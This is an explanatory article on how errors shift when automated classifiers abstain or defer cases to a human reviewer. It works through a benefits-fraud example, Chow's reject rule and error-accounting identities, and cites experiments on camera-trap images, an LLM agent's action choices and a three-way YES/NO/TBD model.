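# How errors move when automated decisions can abstain or defer to a person

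## What it means for an automated decision to abstain or be passed to a person

In classification with abstention, a computer program decides some cases and leaves others undecided. Programs that sort loan applications, medical scans or benefit claims normally return an answer for every case, even when it is little better than a guess. With abstention, an undecided case may wait, go through a further test, or go to a person. If a person takes over the case and their decision stands, this is called deferral. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) lists job screening, predictive policing, medical diagnosis and credit scoring as fields where giving no answer can be better than risking a wrong one.

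A program makes no errors on cases it does not decide, so abstaining more often can only reduce its own errors. The effect on the pipeline, meaning the program and whoever or whatever handles the remaining cases, is much harder to predict because it depends on what happens to those cases.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. When there are only two classes, the one the user is looking for is by convention called positive and the other negative. For an agency that screens benefit claims for fraud, "fraudulent" is positive and "honest" is negative.

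Most classifiers first compute a score, here a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the case is positive, and then compare it with a threshold to assign the class. At a threshold of 0.5, the agency's system marks a claim as fraudulent if it scores 0.5 or more and clears it otherwise. The scoring method is learned from training data, a collection of past cases with known answers. The agency chooses the threshold and can change it quickly without altering the rest of the system.

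A false positive is a case that the system labels positive but is truly negative, such as an honest claim that the agency treats as fraud. A false negative is a case that the system labels negative but is truly positive, such as a fraudulent claim that the agency pays. Lowering the threshold marks more claims as fraudulent, which can only reduce false negatives and increase false positives.

The base rate is the share of cases in a stated population that are truly positive. If 1,000 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, the base rate is 10%. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that 70% of the claims scored 0.7 are fraudulent. But a calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. With a base rate of 10%, a program that scored every claim 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for separating fraudulent claims from legitimate ones. Calibration also holds only for a particular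 population, so scores that were calibrated last year may not be after the mix of claimants changes.

### A running example

The following figures are invented. An agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and a classifier with calibrated scores sorts them into six groups. The last two columns show the outcome if the system decides every claim at a threshold of 0.5.

| Group | Score | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest | Decision at 0.5 | Errors |
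|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 6,000 | 60 | 5,940 | honest | 60 false negatives |
| B | 0.05 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | honest | 100 false negatives |
| C | 0.20 | 900 | 180 | 720 | honest | 180 false negatives |
| D | 0.40 | 500 | 200 | 300 | honest | 200 false negatives |
| E | 0.70 | 400 | 280 | 120 | fraudulent | 120 false positives |
| F | 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 20 | fraudulent | 20 false positives |
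| All | | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | | 680 errors |

The system makes 540 false negatives and 140 false positives, 680 errors in all. Its full-coverage error rate, meaning its error rate when it must decide every case, is therefore 6.8%.

Because the scores are calibrated, clearing every claim in a group with score *s* is wrong for a share *s* of them, and marking every claim as fraudulent is wrong for a share 1 − *s*. The better decision has an error rate of min(*s*, 1 − *s*). A threshold of 0.5 picks the better decision in each group, so 680 is the fewest errors possible with these scores when every claim is decided.

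The total does not show how unevenly the errors are split between fraudulent and honest claimants. The system misses 540 of the 1,000 frauds, more than half, but accuses 140 of the 9,000 honest claimants, fewer than 2%. Errors also occur where the scores are more certain. Almost everyone in Group A is honest, but the group is so large that it still includes 60 undetected frauds.

### The origin of abstention

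The option to abstain grew out of work on machines for reading cheques and other business documents. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, set it out in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). The computer vision bibliography VisionBib, in its section *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, credits the paper with first introducing rejection, the older word for abstention, into classification.

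The machine Chow described reads numerals printed in magnetic ink. It magnetises each printed character, uses a read head to turn the character's shape into an electrical signal, and samples the voltage at several points. In a simple version, each possible character has its own channel, which measures how well the samples match that character, and the machine picks the character whose channel has the highest output. This never fails when the printing is perfect and the equipment is noiseless, but if the printing has deteriorated, two channels may respond almost equally. The machine can guard against a misreading by rejecting the character whenever the second-highest output exceeds a set fraction of the highest.

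Chow assigned a loss to each outcome. A correct reading has the smallest loss, a refusal has a larger one, and a misreading has the largest, because undetected errors are the most serious concern in a machine that reads characters. Losses may also differ between misreadings. In Chow's example, registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine. Chow derived the best possible rule for refusing from these losses.

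The same paper describes a character-reading machine that makes no errors. It identifies a character only when no other character could have produced the observed signal, and it refuses the rest. This is possible only if the noise is bounded, so that each character has some signals that no other character can produce. The refusal rate depends on the style of the characters and how much the printing has deteriorated.

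Modern systems keep this structure. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, describe a pair of functions: a predictor, which proposes a class, and a rejector, which determines whether the proposal is issued. In a common version, the rejector compares the probability of the most likely class with a threshold *t* and withholds the decision if the probability is lower. Raising *t* should make the remaining decisions more reliable, but it also increases abstentions.

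With two classes, the more likely one has probability max(*s*, 1 − *s*). A single threshold *t* on confidence therefore sets two thresholds on the score, 1 − *t* and *t*, and the system abstains between them. If the benefits agency sets *t* at 0.65, its system abstains on scores between 0.35 and 0.65, a range that includes only group D.

The abstention rate is the share of all cases that the system does not decide itself, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Coverage is the share it does decide, 95%. The selective error rate is the share of those decided cases that the system gets wrong, here 480 of 9,500, or about 5.1%. The error rate does fall from 6.8%, but the two percentages have different denominators, and the 5.1% excludes the 500 claims in group D.

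### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Group D is hard because the information in the claims does not separate its frauds from its honest claimants. Abstaining for this reason is called ambiguity rejection, and it typically concerns cases close to the boundary between the classes. A model can also abstain because a case is unlike its training data, which is called novelty rejection. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of a medical model with a filter that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Such patients need not be close to the boundary between the classes.

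Abstaining because of ambiguity and abstaining because of novelty call for different remedies. Ruggieri and Pugnana tie ambiguity to uncertainty from randomness in the event itself, which more data of the same kind will not remove, and novelty to a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, following an earlier survey, list overlapping classes and wrongly labelled training examples as sources of ambiguity, and rare cases and differences between the training data and the data met in use as sources of novelty. The division is less clean in practice, because an abstention that looks like ambiguity may come from wrong labels that someone could correct.

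Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use for abstention, distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. For each new case, it tests every possible label and keeps those that would not make the case look too unusual compared with earlier examples. With two classes, the system issues a decision only if exactly one label remains. It abstains if both remain, because the case is ambiguous, or if neither remains, because the case is novel.

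A threshold on the ordinary score offers no such protection. Suppose the agency introduces a new benefit, and the classifier gives the first fraudulent claims for it a score of 0.01 because they resemble nothing it has flagged before. These claims land in group A, far from the abstention band, and the agency pays them. The figures in the running example exclude this case because they assume the scores are calibrated for all 10,000 claims.

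### From rejection to deferral

As early as 1970, in a second paper on the subject, Chow wrote that a rejected pattern goes to exceptional handling, such as a second scan or manual inspection. But Chow's mathematics assigned a rejection a loss fixed in advance, regardless of who handled the case next or how well.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, put the next decision-maker into the calculation and named the result "learning to defer". Their pipeline has two stages. An automated model either decides a case or passes it on, and an outside decision-maker, who may have information that the model lacks, settles whatever it passes. For a single case, let *a* be 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it decides, let *m* be the loss from the model's decision, and let *c* be a fixed charge for abstaining. Leaving aside details of the training, the older approach seeks to minimise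 the sum over all cases of

(1 − *a*) · *m* + *a* · *c*

Deferral replaces the fixed charge with *h*, the loss from the other decision-maker's own decision on that case:

(1 − *a*) · *m* + *a* · *h*

A designer can still add a penalty for the person's time. If *h* is the same for every case, for instance because the person is never wrong, the two approaches are equivalent. Rejection is therefore a special case of deferral in which the next decision-maker's skill does not vary from case to case.

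In practice, the person's accuracy varies from case to case, and this can reverse the decision to pass a case on. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is very inaccurate on a form without pigment. Uncertainty alone would be a reason to send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the model's answer. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should instead pass on more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest. A band of scores cannot account for this, because the doctor may handle one case better than another with the same score.

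Deferral is one narrow form of cooperation between people and machines. A judge who reads a risk score before setting bail uses the system's advice but decides every case, whereas in deferral either the system or the person decides each case. Dividing cases this way can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with artificial data that has four classes and two binary features. The program sees one feature and the person sees the other, so neither can identify the class alone. Even an ideal deferral rule, which picks the correct party whenever one of them is correct, misclassifies some cases, while a method that uses both features classifies all of them correctly.

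### The question about errors

Chow observed in 1970 that the trade between errors and rejections is "seldom one for one", because a machine that rejects cases it would have got wrong also rejects some it would have got right. For example, when the agency's system abstains on Group D, it removes 200 errors from its record, but also 300 correct decisions.

The next step determines what replaces them. If the 500 claims go to a reviewer who decides 50 of them wrongly, the pipeline makes 530 errors, down from 680. If the reviewer decides 250 wrongly, the pipeline makes 730. The selective error rate is 5.1% in both cases. The reviewer may also make a different kind of mistake. The system's 200 errors in group D were all frauds that it cleared, but a suspicious reviewer may block payments to honest claimants. If nobody decides the claims, group D has no wrong decisions, but 300 honest people are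 waiting for their money.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists over-reliance on imperfect experts and an unequal spread of errors across subgroups among the risks of any deferral system. A lower selective error rate can hide the errors involved in both. A designer can reduce the system's errors, false positives, false negatives, the reviewer's errors, errors against one group of claimants, or the number of abstentions. When one of these falls, which other one rises, and is that rise unavoidable?

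## Counting the errors among decided, deferred and abstained cases

To find out which errors rise when others fall, the benefits agency has to account for every claim it receives, including those its system does not decide. For each claim, it records the true label, the final outcome and who decided it. Suppose the system abstains on the 900 claims in groups D and E of the running example, and a reviewer decides them, clearing 40 fraudulent claims and marking 50 honest ones as fraudulent.

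| Who decided | Outcome | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | marked fraudulent | 180 | 20 (false positives) | 200 |
| System | cleared | 340 (false negatives) | 8,560 | 8,900 |
| Reviewer | marked fraudulent | 440 | 50 (false positives) | 490 |
| Reviewer | cleared | 40 (false negatives) | 370 | 410 |
| Nobody | undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

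The pipeline makes 380 false negatives and 70 false positives, a total of 450 errors in 10,000 claims and a pipeline error rate of 4.5%. Every row counts towards the same 10,000 claims, so the agency can add errors from different rows, but it could not add the system's error rate on 9,100 claims to the reviewer's error rate on 900. The row for undecided claims belongs in the table even when it is empty, because without it a growing backlog could lower the pipeline error rate unnoticed.

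The true labels are the hardest part to obtain. Nobody normally investigates a claim after the system clears it, so in the agency's files the 340 missed frauds look just like the 8,560 honest claims. The agency can estimate the number of missed frauds from a random sample. If auditors investigate 500 of the 8,900 cleared claims and find 19 frauds, the estimate is 19/500 × 8,900, or about 340, with a 95% interval of roughly 190 to 490. The reviewer's decisions also need an independent check, because if the agency treats those decisions as the true labels, the reviewer's error rate is zero by definition.

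### How abstention divides the system's errors

The table omits the answers the system would have given on the 900 claims in groups D and E. Judging whether abstention helped requires these tentative answers.

For each case, let *e* be 1 if the system's answer is wrong, or would have been wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let *d* be 1 if the system decides the case and 0 if it abstains. Since *d* is either 1 or 0,

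*e* = *e* · *d* + *e* · (1 − *d*)

The average of *e* over all cases is the full-coverage error rate. The average of *e* · *d* is the share of all cases that the system decides wrongly. By the standard formula in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), this share equals coverage times the selective error rate. The same reasoning applies to the abstained cases and gives the partition identity:

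full-coverage error rate = coverage × selective error rate + abstention rate × would-be error rate

The would-be error rate is the error rate the system would have had on the cases it abstained on. When the agency's system abstains on D and E, it still makes 360 errors on the other 9,100 claims and sets aside 320 on the 900:

6.8% = 0.91 × 3.96% + 0.09 × 35.6% = 3.6% + 3.2%

In counts, 680 = 360 + 320. The selective error rate has fallen from 6.8% to 4.0% before anyone has corrected a single claim.

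The identity holds whether or not the scores are calibrated, and for any abstention rule. The classifier must stay fixed, however, because retraining may change the tentative answers and therefore the total of 680 errors. The identity also holds separately for false negatives and false positives. The 540 false negatives divide into 340 on decided claims and 200 on abstained ones, and the 140 false positives divide into 20 on decided claims and 120 on abstained ones.

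*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends generalized risk, which corresponds to the first term of the identity, here 3.6%. Its denominator is all cases, so a few errors cannot dominate it when coverage is low. If the system decided only the 200 claims in group F, its selective error rate would be 10%, but its 20 errors would be only 0.2% of all claims. However, any abstention lowers generalized risk, even abstention at random. If the system abstained on a random tenth of all claims, the selective error rate would stay at about 6.8%, but generalized risk would fall to about 6.1%. The paper compares systems by averaging generalized risk over the full range of coverage. Someone judging a pipeline at one setting also needs to know the abstention rate.

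If a vendor's system hides its tentative answers, the agency may be unable to calculate the second term. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat hidden answers as missing data and try to estimate how a classifier would have performed if it had not been allowed to abstain. When a system always abstains on certain cases, an evaluator can't infer its answers there from its visible decisions, and those answers could be arbitrarily bad. The evaluator can estimate the missing performance if the test cases are independent of the training data and every kind of case has some chance of receiving a decision. The second condition means that the system has to abstain partly at random, and Choe and colleagues suggest that policy may have to enforce this in safety-critical uses. A buyer can avoid the problem by requiring the vendor to log every tentative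 answer.

### When a reviewer decides the abstained cases

If the agency sends all 900 claims to a reviewer, the reviewer's errors replace the 320 that the system would have made:

pipeline error rate = coverage × selective error rate + abstention rate × reviewer's error rate

The reviewer's error rate here refers only to the claims the reviewer receives. Subtracting the partition identity from this pipeline identity leaves the effect of deferral:

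pipeline error rate − full-coverage error rate = abstention rate × (reviewer's error rate − would-be error rate)

Deferral therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the system would have been on the same claims. The system would have made 320 errors on the 900 deferred claims, so the break-even error rate for the reviewer is 35.6%. A reviewer with an error rate of 10% makes 90 errors, which gives the total of 450 in the table. At 40%, the reviewer makes 360 errors and the pipeline makes 720, which is 40 more than the system would have made alone.

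An error rate of 5% on ordinary claims is well below the break-even rate of 35.6%, but the agency can't assume that a reviewer who achieves it will do as well on the claims in D and E. Those claims are hard for the system and may be hard for people too, and reviewers may also behave differently when they see only difficult cases.

The break-even rate also varies within the 900 claims, at 40% in group D and 30% in group E. A reviewer who is wrong on 35% of the claims in each group would remove 25 errors from D but add 20 in E, for a net reduction of 5. In group A, where the system is wrong on 1% of claims, even a reviewer who is wrong on 10% would turn 60 errors into 600. The overall break-even rate is enough to judge a deferral rule as a whole, but not to choose which claims to defer.

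### Reviewing only one kind of decision

Many pipelines send people only the cases that the system has flagged, which limits the errors reviewers can correct. A reviewer can keep or reverse each flag. Reversing a fraud flag removes a false positive if the claim is honest and creates a false negative if it is fraudulent. Reviewing only flagged claims therefore cannot reduce false negatives.

At a threshold of 0.5, the agency's system flags the 600 claims in groups E and F, of which 460 are fraudulent and 140 honest. A perfect reviewer of the flagged claims would remove all 140 false positives but leave all 540 false negatives. A reviewer who wrongly cleared 46 of the 460 frauds would raise false negatives to 586. If people instead review only the cleared claims, false positives cannot fall below 140. A perfect reviewer could then catch all 540 missed frauds, but would have to examine 9,400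 claims.

These limits hold only while the threshold stays fixed. At a threshold of 0.4, the system would also flag the 500 claims in group D. It would catch 200 more frauds, reducing false negatives to 340, but false positives would rise to 440 until reviewers cleared the honest claims. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026) describes how ecologists often take this approach when they use software to find animals in photographs. They set a low detection threshold because a person can review a false detection, whereas a missed animal is difficult to recover.

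### Correct decisions set aside

Abstaining on D and E also sets aside 580 correct decisions, 64% of the 900 claims. The system would have cleared 300 honest claimants in D and caught 280 frauds in E, so abstaining on those claims was unnecessary.

Needless abstentions take up reviewers' time and create an opportunity for new errors. A reviewer can improve on the system only in the 320 claims it would have got wrong, and can at best match it on the other 580. If 60 of the reviewer's 90 errors fall among those 580, the reviewer has corrected 290 of the system's errors and introduced 60 new ones, a net reduction of 230. An agency that looks only at the net figure will not notice the 60 people whose cases the reviewer got wrong and the system would have decided correctly.

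Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, divide cases into four sets according to whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong and whether the system issues or withholds it. They derive three measures from these sets:

- Nonrejected accuracy is the share of issued answers that are right. For the agency it rises from 93.2% without abstention to 96.0% with abstention on D and E.
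- Classification quality is the share of all cases in which the system either issues a right answer or withholds a wrong one. It falls from 93.2% to 90.6%.
- Rejection quality compares the ratio of wrong to right answers among withheld cases with the same ratio among all cases. It is about 7.6, so the abstentions do fall mainly where errors are concentrated.

The first two measures give different answers about whether abstention helped. Nonrejected accuracy ignores needless abstentions. Classification quality counts each one as heavily as a wrong decision, so under that measure the 580 right answers set aside outweigh the 320 wrong ones withheld. Which measure gives the better answer depends on how much harm a needless abstention does, and counting cases doesn't measure that harm.

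### Error tables from three experiments

Potlapally and colleagues measured what happens when a pipeline must decide the cases it would otherwise leave for review. Their detector marks regions of a photograph that may contain an animal. Software then compares each region with examples that an expert has labelled, and it names the species, clears the region as background or defers it. Each run used at most 800 expert labels, and the results are averages over five runs with different random choices. One dataset, ENA24, contains photographs from camera traps, with 21 classes of animal. Its 11,065 regions ended up as follows:

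| Final outcome | Regions | Share of all regions |
|---|---|---|
| Animal correctly identified | 7,078 | 64.0% |
| Background correctly cleared | 1,110 | 10.0% |
| Animal assigned to the wrong class | 327 | 3.0% |
| Animal cleared as background | 216 | 2.0% |
| Background identified as an animal | 91 | 0.8% |
| Still deferred | 1,443 | 13.0% |
| Reviewed by the expert | 800 | 7.2% |

The researchers then forced a decision on every region that was still deferred. The share of animals assigned to the wrong class rose from 3.4% to 6.7%, and the share cleared as background rose from 2.3% to 7.3%. On a second camera-trap dataset, LoTE-Animal, these shares rose from 3.0% to 7.2% and from 4.1% to 9.2%, respectively. Two datasets of aerial photographs had almost no deferred regions left at the end, so forcing decisions changed little there.

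Forcing also produced more correct decisions. On ENA24, correct decisions rose from 74.0% to 79.4% of all regions, a gain of about 600 regions. Roughly 850 of the 1,443 forced decisions were therefore wrong, an error rate of about 59%. The same arithmetic gives about 55% for LoTE-Animal. An expert who took over the deferred ENA24 regions would make fewer errors than forcing did if they were wrong on fewer than about 59% of them. But forcing decided about four in ten of those regions correctly, so by that standard their deferral was needless.

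The rule also affected which errors appeared. It named an animal only if the evidence met several conditions and labelled everything else background. A rule that always chose the most likely animal would presumably have labelled fewer animals as background and misidentified more.

The experiment does not measure human error, because the expert's answers came from the datasets' existing labels. Some of those labels were wrong. In one photograph, the software correctly identified a wild turkey that the annotators had missed, and the evaluation scored this as an error. The table also excludes animals that the detector missed. By the looser of two matching standards, the detector found 98.7% of the animals in camera-trap images.

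Software agents carry out tasks by choosing among actions, and a wrong choice can be a premature action or an unnecessary delay. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, tested how the available alternatives affect the balance between these two errors. They used Jev, a commercial model that picks one action from a fixed list. Each of the 240 decisions offered 25 actions, including one near miss that would have been correct if one fact had been different. The near miss was an irreversible action in one version and a request for information in the other. The correct action and its similarity to the near miss were the same in both versions.

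| Share of all decisions in each version | Near miss is irreversible | Near miss seeks information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Wrongly took an irreversible action | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Wrongly put off acting | 5.8% | 12.5% |

Replacing the irreversible near miss with a request for information reduced irreversible errors by 8.3 percentage points and raised errors of delay by 6.7. Both 95% intervals exclude zero. The experiment shows that two systems with similar accuracy can do very different amounts of irreversible damage. It does not establish that the total number of errors stayed the same, because the interval for the change in accuracy runs from −5.0 to +6.7 points.

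The result also counts against the idea that a model has a fixed tendency to delay. In an earlier exploratory study by Wu and Lim, 60% of 366 errors were deferrals, but in a later controlled study they could identify 11.5% of 208 errors as deferrals. They withdrew the claim that deferral was the model's typical failure. These results all come from one proprietary model, and "deferral" here means that the agent delays acting, not that a person takes over.

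A system can also learn abstention as one of its answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a model to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). Most of the data were pairs of sentences, for which the right answer is YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if it contradicts it, and TBD if it does neither. The paper gives the number of each kind of error on 44,597 test cases. Subtracting these from the class totals gives the number of correct answers.

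| True label | Model answers YES | Model answers NO | Model answers TBD | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 12,539 | 994 | 1,350 | 14,883 |
| NO | 1,014 | 13,108 | 1,528 | 15,650 |
| TBD | 1,729 | 1,143 | 11,192 | 14,064 |
| All | 15,282 | 15,245 | 14,070 | 44,597 |

Of the 7,758 errors, 2,872 are premature answers to cases that the evidence does not settle, 2,878 are needless abstentions, and 2,008 confuse YES with NO. The selective error rate among the 30,527 decided cases is 16.0% if premature answers count as errors and 6.6% if only confusions of YES with NO count. This choice does not arise in the benefits example, because every claim is either fraudulent or honest even if the agency cannot tell which.

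Chandrasekaran also compares the model with a version forced to answer only YES or NO. The forced version's macro F1, an average of accuracy scores for the three classes, is 0.495, compared with 0.825 for the original. Much of this gap comes from the scoring. A model that can never answer TBD scores zero on that class, so its average cannot exceed two thirds, however well it separates YES from NO.

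Chandrasekaran argues that a premature answer can be worse than a needless abstention, because it may lead to an unsupported action, while the abstention usually leads only to a review. A user who agrees can require a higher probability before the model answers YES or NO. This would turn some of the 2,872 premature answers into correct abstentions, but it would also turn some of the 25,647 correct YES and NO answers into needless abstentions.

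## Choosing when to abstain: the exchange rate between errors and abstentions

A designer choosing when a system should abstain has to decide how many abstentions one avoided error is worth. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and *t* for an abstention. At *t* = 0.25, four abstentions are as bad as one error.

Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of *t*. If the system would get a case wrong with probability *p*, deciding the case has an expected penalty of *p*, so the system should abstain whenever *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper.

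With two classes and a calibrated score *s*, the probability of error is min(*s*, 1 − *s*), so the system abstains on scores between *t* and 1 − *t*. At *t* = 0.25, the benefits agency abstains on scores between 0.25 and 0.75, which means groups D and E. If *t* is 0.5 or more, the system never abstains, because even a coin toss between two classes is wrong only half the time. In some papers, such as Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), *t* is instead the confidence a system needs before it decides, which is 1 − *t* in the notation used here.

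Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a wrong decision costs the agency 400 euros and an abstention costs 100, *t* is 0.25. When a reviewer takes over the abstained cases, *t* has to account for the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. If the reviewer is wrong on 10% of the claims and their time on each claim costs 0.15 times as much as a wrong decision, *t* is again 0.25. Using a single *t* assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable on every case and that false positives and false negatives do equal harm. Later sections drop both assumptions.

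### The order of abstention

As the price falls, the system abstains on the groups with the highest probability of error first. In the running example, the order is D, E, C, F, B, A:

| Group added | Claims | Errors removed per abstention | Total abstentions, share of all claims | Errors left, share of all claims | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| D | 500 | 0.40 | 5% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
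| E | 400 | 0.30 | 9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| C | 900 | 0.20 | 18% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| F | 200 | 0.10 | 20% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| B | 2,000 | 0.05 | 40% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| A | 6,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 0% | no decisions |

Removing one error takes 2.5 abstentions in group D but 100 in group A. Additional abstentions remove fewer errors because the system has already abstained on its most doubtful cases.

### How the price links errors to abstentions

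Let *E*(*t*) be the errors and *R*(*t*) the abstentions under Chow's rule at price *t*, both as shares of all cases. If the price falls very slightly, the system also abstains on the cases whose probability of error is almost exactly *t*. If these cases are a share *dR* of the total, they would have produced a share *t* · *dR* of errors. The change in errors is therefore

*dE* = −*t* *dR*

The threshold is the expected number of errors avoided by the last abstention. At a threshold of 0.25, the last case set aside had about a one in four chance of being an error. The table shows the same relation for whole groups of cases. Adding group E raises abstentions by 4 percentage points and lowers errors by 1.2 points, which is 0.30 errors avoided per added abstention.

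At a price of zero, the system abstains on every case that it has any chance of getting wrong, so it makes no errors. Raising the price from 0 to *t* returns cases to the system, and each one adds its own probability of error. Adding these up gives

*E*(*t*) = −∫ *s* *dR*(*s*), from 0 to *t*

The minus sign is there because *R* falls as the price rises. When the scores come in groups, the integral is a simple sum. At a price of 0.25, the system decides groups A, B, F and C, so the sum is

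0.01 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.036

This matches the 360 errors in 10,000 claims. Integrating by parts gives a formula for the total cost per case:

*E*(*t*) + *t* · *R*(*t*) = ∫ *R*(*s*) *ds*, from 0 to *t*

The left side is the cost of errors plus the cost of abstentions, and no other rule that uses the same scores can make it smaller. For the agency it is 0.036 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0585. Deciding every claim would cost 0.068, abstaining only on D would cost 0.0605, and abstaining on C as well as D and E would cost 0.063. The right side is the area under a graph of the abstention rate against the price:

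| Price | Abstention rate | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 100% | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 40% | 0.0160 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 20% | 0.0100 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 18% | 0.0180 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 9% | 0.0045 |
| Total | | 0.0585 |

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) credits both integral relations to Chow's 1970 paper and applies them to telling apart two similar quantum states. In one example, an abstention counts as 0.3 of an error, and the best strategy abstains in 72.4% of trials and is wrong in 4.3%, for a total loss of 0.26. A designer who asks only for the lowest selective error rate has in effect set the penalty for abstaining to zero, and the paper points out that always abstaining is then as good as any other strategy, so there is no reason to run the experiment.

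The right side of the area formula contains only abstention rates, so if the scores are calibrated, the agency can calculate its error rate from unlabelled claims. When an abstention counts as half an error, the agency abstains on nothing, and the whole area under the graph, 0.068, is the full-coverage error rate. The calculation is only as good as the calibration, so the agency still needs some labelled claims to check the calibration.

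There is also a limit on how often Chow's rule can abstain:

*R*(*t*) ≤ full-coverage error rate / *t*

Hellman and Raviv give a short proof that the abstention rate *R*(*t*) is at most the full-coverage error rate divided by *t*. Every abstained case has a probability of error above *t*, so by the partition identity these cases contribute at least *t* · *R*(*t*) to the full-coverage error rate. For the agency at *t* = 0.25, the limit is 0.068/0.25, or 27.2%. This is well above the actual abstention rate of 9%, but a buyer can calculate it from the full-coverage error rate before seeing any scores.

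### An early measurement: handprinted digits in 1992

One of the first large comparisons of systems that could abstain showed diminishing returns. In 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published results from a contest in which more than 40 systems read handprinted characters. The digit test had 58,646 images, and most entrants attached a confidence value to each answer. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) used these values to plot each system's selective error rate as it rejected 0 to 15% of the digits.

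One formula fitted nearly all the curves. In terms of errors as a share of all digits, it describes an exponential fall towards a floor:

*E* = (*e*₀ − *e*ₘᵢₙ) · exp(−*R*/*r*₀) + *e*ₘᵢₙ

Here *e*₀ is the full-coverage error rate, *e*ₘᵢₙ is the floor, and *r*₀ sets how quickly the errors fall. The slope of this curve gives the share of wrong answers among the next digits to be rejected, which corresponds to *t* in Chow's rule. By the fitted values for IBM's entry, about 64% of the first digits rejected were wrong. That share fell to 24% once the system had rejected 5% of all digits, and to 9% at 10%. At the same three points, the selective error rate was 3.5%, 1.5% and 0.7%.

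Geist and Wilkinson called this process inherently inefficient because a perfect one would reject only wrong answers, but that would require knowing which answers are wrong. If some digits are truly ambiguous, even the best possible rule rejects some correct answers, and its returns diminish as Chow's relation describes. The machines could still have improved. Geist classified 10,000 of the digits himself, set aside 1.2% as ambiguous and got 0.35% of the rest wrong. The best machine had more than four times that error rate at the same rejection rate, although this compares the machines with only one person.

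Two unusual entries show why a designer should look at the whole curve. An entry labelled OCRSYS had the lowest error rate when it classified every digit, about 1.6%, less than half of IBM's. But its confidence values hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Only about 6% of the digits it rejected first were wrong, and after it had rejected 10% of the digits, its selective error rate was still 1.5%, twice that of IBM's entry.

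For 90% of the digits it rejected, the other entry's answer was a deliberately impossible character, and so certain to be wrong. This raised its full-coverage error rate and made it seem to reject wrong answers very efficiently, without improving any decision. A vendor could do the same today by supplying poor tentative answers for the cases on which its system abstains.

### Three ways to set the threshold

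An agency may not be able to say how many abstentions an error is worth. It may know instead how many claims its reviewers can handle, or what error rate the law allows. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare three ways to state the problem:

- Minimise the total cost, given a fixed cost for each abstention.
- Minimise the selective error rate, given a limit on the abstention rate.
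- Minimise the abstention rate, given a limit on the selective error rate.

They prove that the same kind of rule solves all three. The system gives the most likely answer when the probability of error is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. The three versions differ only in how they set the threshold and how they treat cases exactly on it. The result also holds for a suboptimal classifier, as long as the rule uses that classifier's own probability of error.

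Suppose the agency's reviewers can handle 700 claims. It should send them all 500 claims in D and 200 of the 400 in E, which leaves 420 errors among the 9,300 claims the system decides. The last abstentions remove 0.30 errors each. A budget of 700 reviews therefore implies an exchange rate of 0.30 errors per abstention, even if the agency never set one.

Suppose instead that the agency must keep its selective error rate at or below 3%. This limit applies to the average, so very safe claims can make up for riskier ones. The agency can decide all of A, B and F and still have room for 388 of the 900 claims in C. It then makes about 258 errors in 8,588 decisions, or 3.0%, and abstains on 14% of claims. The correct threshold is a probability of error of 0.20, far above the target of 0.03. A natural mistake is to use the target itself as the threshold, which would leave only group A, with a selective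 error rate of 1% and an abstention rate of 40%. Franc and colleagues show that the threshold for this version of the problem is never below the target.

The agency has to choose which 388 of the 900 claims in C to decide, even though all 900 have the same score. Franc and colleagues choose at random. An agency that cannot defend a lottery between similar claimants could abstain on all of C, which would raise its abstention rate to 18%. The problem mostly disappears when scores vary continuously and few cases lie exactly on the threshold. It never arises with a fixed exchange rate between errors and abstentions, because deciding and abstaining are then equally good for any case on the threshold.

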